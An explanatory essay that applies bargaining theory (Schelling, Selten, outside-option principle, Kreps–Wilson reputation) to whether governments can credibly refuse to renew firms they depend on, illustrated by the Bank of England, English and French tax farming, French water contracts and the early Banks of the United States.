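# Can a Government Credibly Threaten Not to Renew a Firm It Depends On?

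## How a threat not to renew works

Governments often hand public work to private firms for a set number of years through a charter, lease, licence or contract. English and French kings leased out the right to collect taxes, the English Parliament chartered a bank that lent it money for war, and the United States government now buys rocket launches and the use of artificial intelligence models from private companies. The firm gets something valuable, often a monopoly or a steady income, and the state keeps the right to refuse another term. Governments hope this right will deter the firm from overcharging or ignoring instructions, since it could lose the business when the term ends.

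The state often comes to need the firm. Refusing to renew then hurts both sides, and the firm knows it. Most of the tools for working out when the firm should still take the threat seriously come from bargaining theory, which economists developed between the 1950s and the 1980s.

### Letting a term run out

A fixed-term privilege is a right that a government grants to a firm, called the incumbent, and that ends on a stated date unless the government grants it again. A non-renewal threat is a statement or hint that the government will let the privilege end on that date. Early termination means ending it sooner, which usually leads to a dispute over whether the firm broke its terms and what the state owes it. Exclusion means barring the firm from other government business, or from a market altogether. Angry officials tend to move from one of these to another, but the consequences differ considerably.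 Non-renewal requires no proof of fault. Exclusion puts at risk everything else the state buys from the firm, so it can do the state far more harm than losing the disputed contract would.

A fixed term helps the state because the privilege lapses if nobody acts. The firm has to win a new law or a new signature, while its opponents only have to block one. Under an open-ended grant, the firm's friends only have to block attempts to end the privilege. This difference can decide the outcome when opinion is evenly divided, as in 1811, when the charter of the first Bank of the United States lapsed by a single vote in each chamber of Congress.

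A dated charter can also continue unless the government acts to end it. The Bank of England's charter of 1694 guaranteed the Bank eleven years, after which Parliament could dissolve it only by giving twelve months' notice and repaying the £1.2 million the Bank had lent to the government. Broz and Grossman (2003), in *Paying for Privilege*, count nine renewals up to 1844 and argue that the date still gave Parliament leverage, because the Bank valued its monopoly and would pay to keep it. Around the renewal of 1742 the Bank made the government an interest-free loan, and in 1764 it gave £110,000 outright and lent more at 3 percent.

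Carrying out the threat, though, would have been expensive. The government would have had to repay its debt, it would have lost the Bank's ability to raise funds, and investors in any replacement would have wanted a higher return after seeing the Bank's investors lose their charter. The timing of the renewals also suggests that the government was often the needier party. Broz and Grossman estimate that each percentage-point worsening of the budget balance, measured against the total budget, made a new charter 6.6 percent more likely. Nine renewals are not many to estimate from, but the 1781 renewal fits. Lord North, the prime minister, renewed the charter five years early, in the middle of the American war, in exchange for £2 million at 3 percent. The member of parliament George Savile complained that "the public had an estate to sell" and was selling several millions' worth of monopoly for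 about £150,000, when peace would bring a better price. North won by 109 votes to 30. Still, the Bank's share price tended to dip slightly before renewals and recover afterwards. War finance may explain part of this, but some investors may have thought that the charter could end.

### What the state depends on, and what else it could use

The British state depended on the Bank of England for credit, which a firm can provide by lending to the state or persuading others to lend. A state can also depend on a firm for revenue, when the firm collects taxes or pays for its privilege with money the treasury cannot easily raise elsewhere. It can depend on a firm for administration, when the firm keeps the accounts, governs a territory or runs a laboratory, and the firm's staff are the ones who know how to do the work. It can depend on a firm for national security, when the armed forces cannot launch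 a satellite or maintain a weapon without it. A state can come to depend on the same firm in several of these ways. The Bank began as a lender, but during the eighteenth century it also came to administer much of the public debt, so dropping it would have meant finding new clerks as well as new sources of credit.

Knowledge is probably the hardest of these things to replace quickly. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1976 that equipment is hard to transfer from one firm to another, and the skill of the people who work with it even harder, so the incumbent has an advantage over every newcomer at renewal. Laffont and Tirole (1987) built a formal model on that argument in *Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity*.

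The state's alternative is whatever it would use if it dropped the incumbent. It may have a rival supplier that could take over the service, or public capacity, meaning its own staff, equipment and knowledge for doing the work. Or it may arrange a phased transfer, in which staff, assets or tasks move to a successor in steps while the service continues. A phased transfer still needs a successor, public or private, but it changes the transition cost, which is the money spent and service lost during the switch.

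French water supply is a good place to see what an alternative is worth, because thousands of towns choose between running their own water service and franchising it to a private company. Chong, Saussier and Silverman (2015), in *Water under the bridge*, found that small municipalities paid a good deal more for franchised water than for publicly supplied water, while large ones on average paid no premium. Large municipalities were also less likely to renew a franchisee that charged an excessive price. In small ones, overcharging made no difference to renewal. An earlier version of the study, Chong, Saussier and Silverman (2012), in *Water under the Bridge*, put the dividing line at 10,000 residents. The explanation offered is that small towns have weaker alternatives. That seems right to me as far as it goes,

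 though large towns also employ more engineers and lawyers, and the study cannot fully separate a good alternative from a competent negotiator.

*Contract renewals, prices and deprivatizations*, by Mayol and Saussier, examines French water contracts in force between 2008 and 2018. At renewal, the firm's share of the water price tended to fall and the municipality's share tended to rise. Municipalities with a larger share were more likely to switch to direct public management at renewal. This may be because a town already doing part of the job can more easily take on the rest. Or towns that plan to take back their water service may take on part of it first.

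### When the firm should believe it

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat. A shop that says it will match a competitor's price cut may just be reporting what it would do anyway. A driver who threatens to ram any car that does not give way would not want to do so, before or after the other driver refuses. He gains only if the other driver believes him, because "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". The listener therefore has to ask what the speaker will want to do once the threat has failed. For renewals, a credible threat is one that the government would gain by carrying out if the firm refused its demands.

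Reinhard Selten turned this into a formal test. Suppose a firm can ask for modest terms or a large concession, the government can then renew or refuse, and refusing would hurt the government more than conceding. If the firm plans to ask for modest terms and the government plans to refuse anything more, neither side gains by changing its own plan alone. This makes the pair of plans a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, but it depends on a refusal that the government would not carry out. Selten therefore required each plan to be the best choice from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when both sides follow their plans. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* gave this condition its present name, subgame perfection, and introduced a stricter one to deal with difficulties it had left. The government's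 plan to refuse fails the test, so the firm asks for the large concession and gets it.

How much a refusal is worth depends on the alternative, but in the standard bargaining model a better alternative improves a party's deal only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1, where each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a factor δ below 1. With no alternatives, the party that proposes first gets 1/(1+δ) and the other gets δ/(1+δ). If δ is 0.9, that is about 0.53 and 0.47. If the second party can walk away to something worth 0.40, nothing changes, since it already gets 0.47 by staying. If the alternative is worth 0.60, the second party gets exactly 0.60, just enough to keep it from leaving.

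This is the outside-option principle: an alternative changes a bargain only if it is worth more than the party would otherwise get from the bargain. Economists had often instead treated the alternative as a floor and split whatever was left above it equally, so that an alternative worth 0.40 would bring the second party 0.70. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested both predictions with real bargainers in *An Outside Option Experiment*, and the outside-option principle performed well.

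This result depends, however, on when a party can leave. In the model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. If a party can instead leave as soon as the other side rejects its offer, there are several equilibria, and the threat to leave is credible in only some of them. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea similarly found that subgame perfection alone allows a wide range of prices when a seller faces two buyers. The principle is therefore more useful for judging what an alternative has to achieve than for calculating the price.

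### A worked example

Suppose a service is worth 100 a year to the state for ten years, and a benefit in year ten counts as much as one today. The incumbent demands concessions worth 30 a year, such as higher fees or an exemption from a rule. Renewal then leaves the state with 70 a year, or 700 in all.

If the state refuses without having prepared, it gets three bad years worth 20 each while it finds and trains a replacement. The replacement is never quite as good as the incumbent, so the remaining seven years are worth 85 each. The total is 60 plus 595, or 655, which is 45 less than the state would get by giving in. The firm can work this out too, so the threat isn't credible.

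Now suppose the state spent 20 before the talks began, perhaps to keep a second supplier in business on small orders or to train its own staff. The transition now takes one year, worth 50, and leaves nine years worth 85 each. The total is 815, which makes the threat credible.

| The state's choice | Value over ten years | Most the firm can extract per year |
|---|---|---|
| Renew at a concession of 30 a year | 700 | – |
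| Refuse, unprepared | 655 | 34.5 |
| Refuse, prepared (20 already spent) | 815 | 18.5 |

The 20 is not subtracted from the 815, because by the time of the talks the state has already spent it, whatever it decides. Even if it were subtracted, the remaining 795 would exceed 700. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (2005) makes the same point about nuisance lawsuits, where sinking costs early can make a threat credible.

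The last column shows the concessions at which the state would be indifferent between renewing and refusing. The service is worth 1,000 over the decade, and an unprepared state will accept concessions of up to 345, or 34.5 a year. A prepared state will accept up to 185, or 18.5 a year. The firm can get this much only if it can make one final offer that the state must either accept or refuse. Preparation costs 20 and lowers the ceiling by 160, though the firm may well keep the contract. If the firm was asking for 30 a year and now settles for 18.5, the state saves 115 over the decade, or 95 after paying for the preparation. Auditors who checked only whether the second supplier ever won the work would miss this saving.

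Even an unprepared state that depends on the firm, then, has some bargaining power. If the firm asked for 40 a year, renewal would be worth only 600, and the state would do better to leave and endure three bad years. Preparation does not always help, however. If the firm asks for only 10 a year, renewal is worth 900 to the state, so by the outside-option principle, a threat to leave for 815 will not get it better terms.

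Whether the threat is credible also depends heavily on how far ahead the decision-maker looks. A minister who cares only about the next four years gets 280 from renewing and 145 from an unprepared refusal (three years at 20 and one at 85), so she will never refuse, whatever the ten-year totals are. With preparation, refusing is worth 305 over the same four years (one year at 50 and three at 85), so even her threat is credible.

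A state can also give up its power to renew without changing its incentives. Schelling pointed out that an executive has a firm position when it negotiates under a law that Congress will not reconvene in time to change, because the other side can see that it cannot give way. A statute that forbids renewal unless the firm meets a condition might work in the same way. Its weak point is the waiver, an official exception that lets an agency keep using a firm it has been told to drop. Once a threat has failed, both sides would like to avoid carrying it out, and a firm that can foresee a waiver will discount the threat. Vague conditions also weaken a threat. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. It had not yet set the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had done so, and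 the plan was not very plausible.

Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into a series of small ones. Ending a foreign aid programme may hurt both sides so much that the recipient does not take the threat seriously, but a small cut for each small misuse of funds is believable, and a few such cuts make the next one more so. A government would apply this to a contract by moving part of the work to another firm after each breach, using a phased transfer as a penalty. This requires a service that can be divided, and office cleaning is much easier to divide than the running of a central bank.

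### Counter-threats and reputation

The firm can also make a counter-threat, which is a threat to withdraw or degrade a service that the state needs, as when Elon Musk said in June 2025 that SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule that carried NASA's astronauts. In the example, suppose that an incumbent facing refusal withholds all help during the changeover, so that the transition years are worth nothing. The value of an unprepared refusal then falls from 655 to 595, and the firm's ceiling rises from 34.5 to 40.5 a year. With preparation, the value of refusal falls from 815 to 765, which is still more than the 700 from renewal. Preparation therefore weakens the counter-threat as well, because it leaves fewer transition years for the firm to disrupt.

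A firm's counter-threat to walk out must also be credible. A firm that walks out loses its fees for the rest of the term and perhaps its other government business, so the threat is weakest when the government is its main customer. A firm with many other buyers may lose little by walking out.

A government that deals with many firms, or with one firm many times, might refuse one renewal at a loss to build a reputation that makes its other threats credible. Selten showed a problem with this reasoning using the example of a chain store that faces a new competitor in one town after another. In each town the competitor decides whether to enter, and if it does, the store either starts a price war, which hurts both, or gives way. In the last town the store has no future competitors to deter, so it gives way. Everybody can predict this, so a price war in the town before would not deter the last competitor,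 and the store gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) solves this problem by adding a little doubt. If competitors think there is a small chance that the store profits from price wars, even a store that does not will fight early on to keep that doubt alive. In the paper's numerical example, competitors start out thinking there is a one-in-ten chance that the store profits from price wars, and each enters only if it thinks a fight is less likely than not. Every competitor before the last three then stays out, however many there are. But if the store gives way even once, competitors conclude for good that it does not profit from price wars.

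If a government takes the store's place in the model and firms asking for concessions take the competitors' place, the government has a reason to carry out a threat even when doing so loses money on the contract at hand. That reason is strongest when many similar contracts lie ahead, as for a city that renews dozens of service contracts a year. It is much weaker for a single contract that comes up once a decade, which is often where the dependence is worst. In the second model in Kreps and Wilson, the competitor also has a reputation to protect, as does a firm that sells to several governments. The result is a game of chicken in which both sides may hold out for a long time, even when it is almost certain from the start that both will lose money in the short run.

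### The cost of being too ready to refuse

Being able to drop a supplier easily also has a drawback, because a firm that expects to lose the contract will stop investing in it. If new equipment costs 30 and saves 5 a year, it pays for itself in six years. With four years left on the contract, the firm will buy it only if it expects the contract to be renewed, or expects to get a fair price for the equipment when it leaves.

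Laffont and Tirole modelled a regulator that contracts with one firm, sees its total costs but not how much it has invested, and may replace it in the second period. The best policy depends on the kind of investment. If a successor could use it, the incumbent invests less for fear of enriching a rival, so the regulator should lean towards keeping the incumbent. If the investment is equipment that helps only the incumbent, the regulator should give the newcomer an edge. Overall, they were rather pessimistic about bringing in a second supplier when large investments are at stake.

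Chong and Huet (2009), in *Partenariats public-privé et investissements de fin de contrat*, looked for underinvestment near the end of contracts in the water services of about 5,000 French municipalities. Water is close to a worst case because pipes last about fifty years, cannot be dug up and used elsewhere, and mostly lie underground, where the town cannot easily check the firm's work. As contracts approached their end, municipalities paid for a growing share of the investment themselves, which is indirect evidence that the firms were holding back. Longer contracts only delay the problem, and promising to compensate the outgoing firm does not solve it, because the firm has reason to overstate the pipes' value and the town has reason to understate it.

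The evidence is mixed. Chong and Huet also report work by Affuso and Newbery on British railways, where operators tended to invest more as their contracts ran out. The operators may have been showing good will. They may also have been raising the cost of replacing them, in which case the new equipment made the state more dependent on them. The French towns used public money to pay for the late investments, which keeps the network in repair without promising the firm another term.

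## Tax farmers in England and France, 1671–1791

The kings of England and France faced a choice much like the one French towns face over water, except that the contract was for collecting taxes and the firm that held it also lent them money. Under tax farming, a government leases out the right to collect a tax. A group of business partners, called a syndicate, promises the crown a fixed yearly rent, hires the collectors, and keeps whatever the tax yields beyond the rent and costs. The partners lose money if collectors steal or smugglers evade the tax, so they watch closely. This suited kings who had few officials and no good way to check on them.

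The farmers lent by paying rent early, sometimes years early, and paying less later. Contemporaries called these loans anticipations. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France*, estimate that French anticipations from 1614 to 1656 ranged from 50 to 130 percent of the lease price. The true figures were probably higher because their data are incomplete.

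### Why auctions gave way to one syndicate

A king who owed money to his tax collector could escape the debt by changing collectors. Antoine Feydeau, who held two French tax farms between 1619 and 1623, lent heavily to the crown. In 1623 the crown pushed him into a worse lease by threatening to default, according to Johnson's *The Cost of Credibility*. Three years later, pressed to lend more, he fled the country and the king seized his property. His case was not unusual, since Johnson found that the crown broke more than a third of the leases it signed between 1598 and 1655. His later paper with Koyama, citing the same historian, puts the share nearer two-thirds.

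At that time the crown auctioned its tax farms, and several bidders were ready to replace any farmer, so its threat to drop one was credible. Farmers who understood this had little reason to lend to the crown. Johnson and Koyama argue that both crowns gave up competitive auctions to solve this problem. A single syndicate that held all the farms could punish a default by refusing to lend or collect taxes. This made the king less likely to default, so the syndicate could lend more. But without auctions, the crown lost its best way of finding out what the taxes were worth.

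Their model shows how much such a syndicate can risk lending. The syndicate lends an amount x in the first half of each lease, and the crown may then keep the money and cancel the lease. If it does, the syndicate never works for it again, and the crown has to collect the tax itself, less efficiently. Let ΔV be a quarter of the difference between what a lease is worth when the syndicate collects the tax and what it is worth when the crown does, and let δ be the weight the crown gives to the next lease relative to the current one. The crown will honour the loan as long as δ is at least (x − ΔV)/(x + ΔV).

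As a hypothetical example, suppose a lease is worth 120 to the syndicate and 80 to the crown, so that ΔV is 10, and that δ is 0.8. The syndicate can then safely lend up to 90. If the crown trains better officials and the lease becomes worth 100 to it, ΔV falls to 5 and the safe loan falls to 45. If the crown becomes as good at collecting as the syndicate, no loan is safe. A crown that learns to collect its own taxes can therefore credibly threaten not to renew the lease, but the same improvement deters the syndicate from lending to it.

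### England drops its customs farmers

James I's government merged the main English customs farms into one, the Great Farm, in 1604. The farmers' loans later helped Charles I to rule without Parliament. In retaliation, Parliament ended their leases in 1641, refused to honour the king's debts to them and fined them £150,000. Johnson's earlier article treats this as the end of tax farming in Britain, but customs farming ended thirty years later. A board of commissioners ran the customs until 1662, when, according to SNAC's archival history *Commissioners of His Majesty's Customs*, the commissioners became the new lessees. The government had thus collected customs itself quite recently, and the king still had his own officers in the ports alongside the farmers' staff.

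The lease that followed ran out at the end of September 1671. Two syndicates competed for the next one, and the winner's leading businessman was Sir William Bucknall, a rich brewer and member of parliament. Pepys Diary's *Alderman William Bucknell* reports a calculation that he and his associates already controlled three-quarters of the excise, the tax on goods sold within the country. British History Online's *Entry Book* (1908) reproduces the terms from the Treasury's books. Nine partners held twenty shares, each requiring an advance of £10,000, and were to pay £600,000 a year for five years for the customs, the duties on wine and vinegar, and the wine licences. By the time the deal collapsed they had advanced £207,400.

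Bucknall then quarrelled with Sir Thomas Clifford, one of the commissioners who ran the Treasury, and on 24 September the crown cancelled the new lease, five days before it was due to start. It also let the old lease expire. But the Treasury afterwards spoke only of an "intended" farm that the partners had "agreed to surrender".

The syndicate's final demands are less clear. Johnson and Koyama, citing C. D. Chandaman's history of the public revenue among other works, mention the quarrel with Clifford, the cost of war with the Dutch and the king's extravagance. Rebates on the rent, called defalcations, may also have been part of the dispute. Farmers could usually claim them when war or some other shock cut trade. The day after the cancellation, according to British History Online's *Minute Book* (1908), the Treasury was pressing the king's customs officers for a certificate about wines so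 that it could settle the farmers' defalcations. These claims were probably the outgoing farmers', but any new syndicate would have wanted the same protection, and the war with the Dutch began the following spring. The partners also seem to have paid for favour at court, since the Treasury allowed them £5,000 in their accounts for the Duchess of Cleveland, the king's former mistress.

The crown's own commissioners were at work by the first days of October. The Treasury minutes for that month, also on British History Online, record the ordinary business of taking over a large organisation. The Treasury reserved the right to appoint every officer in the port of London except the tidesmen, who boarded incoming ships. The officer who received the duty on imports had to give security of £1,200, a tidesman £100, and the collector of a provincial port at least a quarter of what his port took in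 a year. The commissioners asked how to find out which goods still belonged to smaller farms, and whether to keep on two men who had been good at seizing smuggled goods for the old farmers. By the end of October the Treasury had created a comptroller of customs accounts at £400 a year, and the king had appointed an agent in Virginia at £250 to count the tobacco leaving for England.

### Who lent the money instead

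The crown still owed the partners £207,400. It gave Sir John Bennet, who had put in £30,000, paper he could use to buy rents from crown land. It promised the others £177,400 plus interest, at £10,000 a month out of the customs, so repayment would take about eighteen months. They would be repaid from the tax they had expected to collect, but would not collect it themselves.

The Treasury found other sources for the cash it had expected from the partners. Sir Stephen Fox, who raised loans for the crown, was due £14,000 from their advance, and on 25 September the Treasury moved this payment to the excise, which was still largely run by tax farmers, including Bucknall. Charles II could drop Bucknall's syndicate at the customs partly because he was not dropping all his lenders at once. He was also selling off rents from crown land, but sales were so slow that in late October the Treasury cut the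 price from eighteen years' rent to seventeen.

The crown also borrowed from London's goldsmith bankers. One of them, Alderman Edward Backwell, had been a partner in the outgoing customs farm, and in October 1671 the Treasury promised to "ever be kind and ready in his aid and assistance" if he was ever short of money. In January 1672 the crown suspended repayment of more than £1 million it owed the bankers, and Backwell was one of the chief victims. The English state had found new customs collectors within days, but three months later it had not replaced the customs farmers as lenders.

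Some ministers wanted the farmers back for this reason. Thomas Osborne, later Earl of Danby and Lord Treasurer from 1673, preferred farming because it gave a firmer basis for credit, and he thought that abandoning it would be disastrous until the crown had another way to borrow. He never got a customs farm. Johnson and Koyama attribute this to the king's inability to credibly promise to repay the farmers. But the excise farmers advanced him £250,000 in 1677, five years after he had defaulted on the bankers, so lenders who collected a tax themselves still had some trust in his promises.

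The crown began collecting the excise directly in 1683, when England was at peace and sudden loans were less necessary than in 1671. New lenders arrived only after the Revolution of 1688, when Parliament took control of spending and, from 1693, guaranteed repayment. The Bank of England, which eventually replaced the tax farmers as a lender, was founded in 1694, so the crown went eleven years without either.

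How much the crown gained by collecting for itself is hard to say. The obvious comparison is with the £600,000 rent that it turned down, but a rent spares the king some of the risk of bad years, whereas the commissioners' receipts rose and fell with trade. Priks (2005), in *Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France*, argues that profits which had gone to farmers and monopolists now went to the government, and that English public finances improved dramatically as a result. Johnson's figures are consistent with this over a longer period. The British government took 17 percent of national income in tax at the start of the eighteenth century and 22 percent at the end, while the French share fell. The farmers had also needed waiters and searchers, and these figures are weak evidence on whether salaried customs officers cost less than the farmers' men, because they cover every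 tax and Britain also raised new ones.

### The General Farm

Louis XIV's finance minister, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, merged the large French tax farms during the 1660s, and by 1681 one syndicate, the Company of General Farms, held them all. It collected the taxes on salt and drink, customs duties at the frontier and inside the country, and later the tobacco monopoly. John Law, the Scottish financier who took charge of the royal debt in 1716, tried to replace the Company with direct collection, but he still appointed thirty of its members to run the new system. When his bank collapsed in 1720, nobody outside the Company seemed competent to deal with the aftermath, and by 1723 it was running the taxes again.

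The crown granted the General Farm six-year leases. Formally, a single man of no importance took each lease, such as the David named in the lease of 1774, and the Farmers General, who numbered sixty by the late eighteenth century, stood surety for him. There was seldom a serious rival, so a minister negotiating a renewal was in practice bargaining with the incumbent. A rival would have needed an enormous amount of capital. The Company's capital fund stood at 92 million livres in 1768, when the rent was 132 million.

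By 1726 the Company routinely gave the finance minister a present when he signed a new lease. Cardinal Fleury, who governed France from that year until the 1740s, received 300,000 livres for each lease, in six instalments of 50,000. If a minister left office early, his successor collected the remaining instalments and so had a reason to want the existing lease to run its full term.

At the renewal of 1774, the Company paid the usual 300,000 livres and added 22,000 livres in pensions for the family of the finance minister, the abbé Terray. Many Farmers General could not raise their share of the capital alone and sold part of it to silent investors, called *croupiers*. In 1776 Terray's successor, Turgot, allowed the list of *croupiers* for the new lease to be published. It included members of Terray's family, the late king's mistress Madame du Barry, and the king himself, so the crown was negotiating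 the rent with a firm in which it held shares.

The rent rose from 80 million livres in 1726 to 144 million in 1786. Johnson attributes most of the increase to higher tax rates, which also made the lease more valuable to the farmers. In some years they earned as much as 37 percent on their investment. A minister could ask for more rent without much danger because the dispute left the rest of the relationship intact, and the farmers could afford to pay a little more.

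Doing without the Company was harder, because the king relied on its credit. Between 1750 and 1768 it lent him 244 million livres, a little over a quarter of his long-term borrowing. (Johnson also attributes about half of the crown's debt in 1764 to it, but that share assumes a total of 124 million livres, and the same article elsewhere gives a total of 2.3 billion for that year.) The Company also serviced debts that the king owed to other people. It paid for this by issuing short-term notes, the *billets des fermes*. The public held about 60 million livres' worth of these notes in 1770, and their value depended on the Company's lease.

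The Company tolerated some losses. The crown failed to pay on the notes in 1759, 1761 and 1770, and each time the Company stopped issuing them temporarily, then resumed. Johnson interprets this with a theory of sovereign debt in which a lender expects some losses in bad years, such as war years, and punishes only avoidable defaults. So the crown could demand more rent, and even pay late, as long as it did not interfere with the lease.

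### Necker's split and d'Ormesson's week

Two finance ministers tried to shrink the Company within four years of each other. Jacques Necker waited for the lease to end in 1780, then split the General Farm's business into three, leaving the Company with salt, tobacco and customs. He also cut the number of Farmers General from sixty to forty. Each of the twenty who left received 1.56 million livres, so nobody lost his investment and the Company did not resist. Necker also agreed to a law reserving future places for the sons of existing farmers.

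Johnson calculates that the crown came out 81.2 million livres ahead, since the managers of the newly separated taxes paid in 50 million and the forty remaining farmers gave bonds. The figure works only if it includes about 62 million livres of these bonds, which were security that the crown would eventually have to return. Much of the gain was therefore another loan. Private managers still collected the taxes, but Necker had moved much of the work out of the Company without a crisis, through something close to a phased transfer.

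In October 1783, weeks after the peace that ended the American war, Henri d'Ormesson cancelled the Company's lease halfway through its term and offered no compensation. Holders of 30 million livres in notes immediately demanded payment, and the Company refused. Thirty of the farmers told Louis XVI in person what would happen to his finances if they defaulted. Within a week the king had dismissed d'Ormesson and restored the lease.

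The farmers' counter-threat was credible because they would have had to carry it out. Without a lease, they had no tax receipts with which to redeem the notes. D'Ormesson's successor, Calonne, gave the Company four more places, and no minister tried again before the Revolution.

The two confrontations look like this side by side, using the figures in the Treasury's entry book and in Johnson.

| | English customs, 1671 | French General Farm |
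|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent | £600,000 | 132 million livres (1768) |
| Farmers' money in the business | £207,400 advance | 92 million capital (1768) and 48.5 million in notes (1767) |
| As a share of one year's rent | 35 percent | 106 percent |
| Who could demand repayment | Nine partners | Anyone holding a note |
| Repayment on cancellation | £10,000 a month | 30 million livres demanded at once (1783) |
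| Result of cancelling | Direct collection within days | Lease restored within a week |

The French figure somewhat overstates the crown's dependence, because part of the 92 million paid for day-to-day tax collection. But the more important difference is probably who held the debt. Charles II owed money to nine men, most of whom had other business with him, and he could repay them in instalments. Louis XVI's creditors included thousands of strangers, each of whom had a reason to demand repayment before the others did.

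### Was it really credit?

Johnson and Koyama's case rests partly on two countries that never handed their taxes to a single syndicate. The Dutch provinces could borrow cheaply from the public, and the Spanish crown could borrow from Genoese bankers. Both farmed out taxes but kept the auctions, and Dutch leases lasted only six months or a year. If the difficulty of collecting taxes had driven kings towards a single syndicate, it should have done so in Spain too, where taxes were at least as fragmented. The need for credit seems to better explain why France and England accepted a single syndicate. It doesn't explain why governments farmed taxes at all, since the Dutch and the Spanish did so without needing loans from tax farmers.

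The week in 1783 also supports the credit explanation, since the farmers talked to the king about notes, interest payments and his ability to borrow. Dependence on revenue doesn't distinguish the two countries. The English customs farms brought in 37 percent of royal revenue in 1640 and the General Farm about 40 percent of French revenue in 1753, yet the English crown later dropped its farmers and the French crown couldn't.

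England fits the credit explanation less well. The crown took over the customs twenty-three years before the Bank of England existed, and its main replacement lenders went unpaid three months later. If credit had been decisive, one would expect Charles II to have settled the quarrel with Bucknall. Johnson and Koyama reply that a break was bound to come eventually because England had simpler taxes and a better customs administration, so the king lost less by collecting for himself. That may be right, but it makes the ability to collect, rather than credit, the deciding factor in England. It also leaves little room for accident. If Clifford and Bucknall had got on better, the lease would have run until 1676, and Danby, who wanted tax farming, would have handled its renewal.

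White (2004), in *From privatized to government‐administered tax collection*, also gives collection a larger part in France, arguing that the crown was slow to change because it found employees hard to monitor and could not borrow cheaply. The farmers earned high returns in exchange for carrying the risk that receipts would fluctuate. French taxes gave people a reason to cheat, since in 1713 the same quantity of salt cost 45 livres in Paris and 60 in the surrounding region. Priks also stresses the cost of monitoring and weighs it against the inefficiency of auctioning the farms. However, collection did not collapse when Necker's managers took over some of the Company's taxes in 1780. These managers were also private men, so this is weak evidence of what royal officials could have done.

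Johnson and Koyama also reject the explanation that kings farmed taxes to get a safe income. Farmers got rebates in wartime, so the king's income was not very safe, and English kings had no obvious reason to become more willing to take risks in 1671 or 1683.

Politics is a more plausible explanation. White argues in *France and the Failure to Modernize Macroeconomic Institutions* that a political system inherited from medieval and early modern France blocked radical reform, and the list of 1776 includes some of the people who would have lost from it. Bribes and shares at court may explain why few ministers wanted to challenge the Company. They are a weaker explanation for why d'Ormesson, who did challenge it, lasted only a few days afterwards, when noteholders were demanding cash.

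The General Farm survived until the Revolution. The National Assembly abolished the salt tax in 1790 and the Farm in March 1791 (Johnson and Koyama date its suppression to 1790), and in 1794 the revolutionary government executed 28 of the farmers, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. By 1791 the Assembly could also pay its bills with *assignats*, paper money backed by land it had confiscated from the Church. The timing fits the credit explanation, but the Assembly was also abolishing the salt tax, the internal customs and the tobacco monopoly, which left little for a tax farmer to collect.

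## The First and Second Banks of the United States, 1811–1836

In February 1791, George Washington signed a law creating the Bank of the United States. Alexander Hamilton, his Treasury secretary, had based the plan on the charter of the Bank of England. The Bank was mostly privately owned and had a twenty-year charter, which Congress let lapse in 1811. Five years later Congress chartered a second Bank on similar terms, and that charter lapsed in 1836. The United States thus twice refused to renew, the first time without preparation and the second after moving its money out of the Bank.

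### What the Banks did for the government

According to Hill's *The First Bank of the United States*, the first Bank held the Treasury's money, paid its bills, lent to it and sent interest to European holders of federal debt. Its eight branches were all in port cities, where the government collected customs duties, and it could move money around the country more easily than any other bank. The Bank's notes were the only banknotes the government accepted for federal taxes. A banknote was then a bank's promise to pay coin to whoever presented it. State-chartered banks issued notes too, but these lost value away from home, so the Bank's notes were the nearest thing to a national currency.

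The Bank routinely took in many notes issued by state banks. When it presented them for coin, the state banks lost reserves and had to lend less, but when it kept them in its vault, the state banks could lend more. This made the Bank a rough regulator of its own competitors, and many state bankers resented it.

The second Bank did the same jobs as the first on a larger scale, with $35 million in capital against the first Bank's $10 million, and eventually 25 branches, according to Hill's *The Second Bank of the United States*. It accounted for about a fifth of the country's bank lending and held 30 to 40 percent of its gold and silver, according to the Economic Historian's *The Second Bank of the United States*. The government owned a fifth of the shares in each Bank. Under both charters, the Treasury secretary could move the government's deposits elsewhere before the term ended. Andrew Jackson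 based his campaign against the second Bank on this power, which nobody had used against the first.

### Five years without a Bank

The first Bank's shareholders asked for a renewal in 1808, and Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin recommended one the following year. Congress did not fully debate it until January 1811, weeks before the charter expired. The House rejected renewal by one vote. The Senate tied 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton, who had opposed the Constitution for giving the federal government too much power, broke the tie against the Bank, as the ABA Banking Journal recounts.

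Congress wanted no concession from the Bank when it let the charter lapse in 1811. Some members thought a national bank unconstitutional, and others disliked the Bank's foreign shareholders. State banks lobbied against renewal because the Bank both competed with them and policed them.

State banks were also the assumed alternative. According to ABA Banking Journal figures, the country had three banks in 1789, 29 in 1800 and more than 100 by 1810. The encyclopedia article *Bank of the United States* counts 117 state banks in 1811 and 143 a year later. They could hold the Treasury's deposits, but none had branches across the country or notes that people trusted everywhere, and nobody knew how they would cope with a war.

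Congress declared war on Britain in June 1812. The British blockade stopped most imports, and with them the customs duties that provided most federal revenue, just as military spending soared. *Economic perspective on the political history of the Second Bank* (Green, 2003) describes what then happened to the banks and the Treasury. State banks issued far more notes than before, and by 1814 most of those outside New England could no longer redeem them in coin. The notes were losing value and circulated mostly locally, so the Treasury had little use for them as tax payments. Taxpayers could not get coin, so they could not pay their taxes. Investors saw this, and even the government's short-term debt sold at a substantial discount.

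The Bank's absence explains only part of the trouble. The blockade would have cut customs revenue anyway, and a bank with $10 million in capital could not have paid for the war. It might also have stopped redeeming its notes in coin, as the Bank of England did in 1797 during Britain's war with France. It is easier to blame the lapse for the lack of a currency that taxpayers could use in every state, because the first Bank had supplied one.

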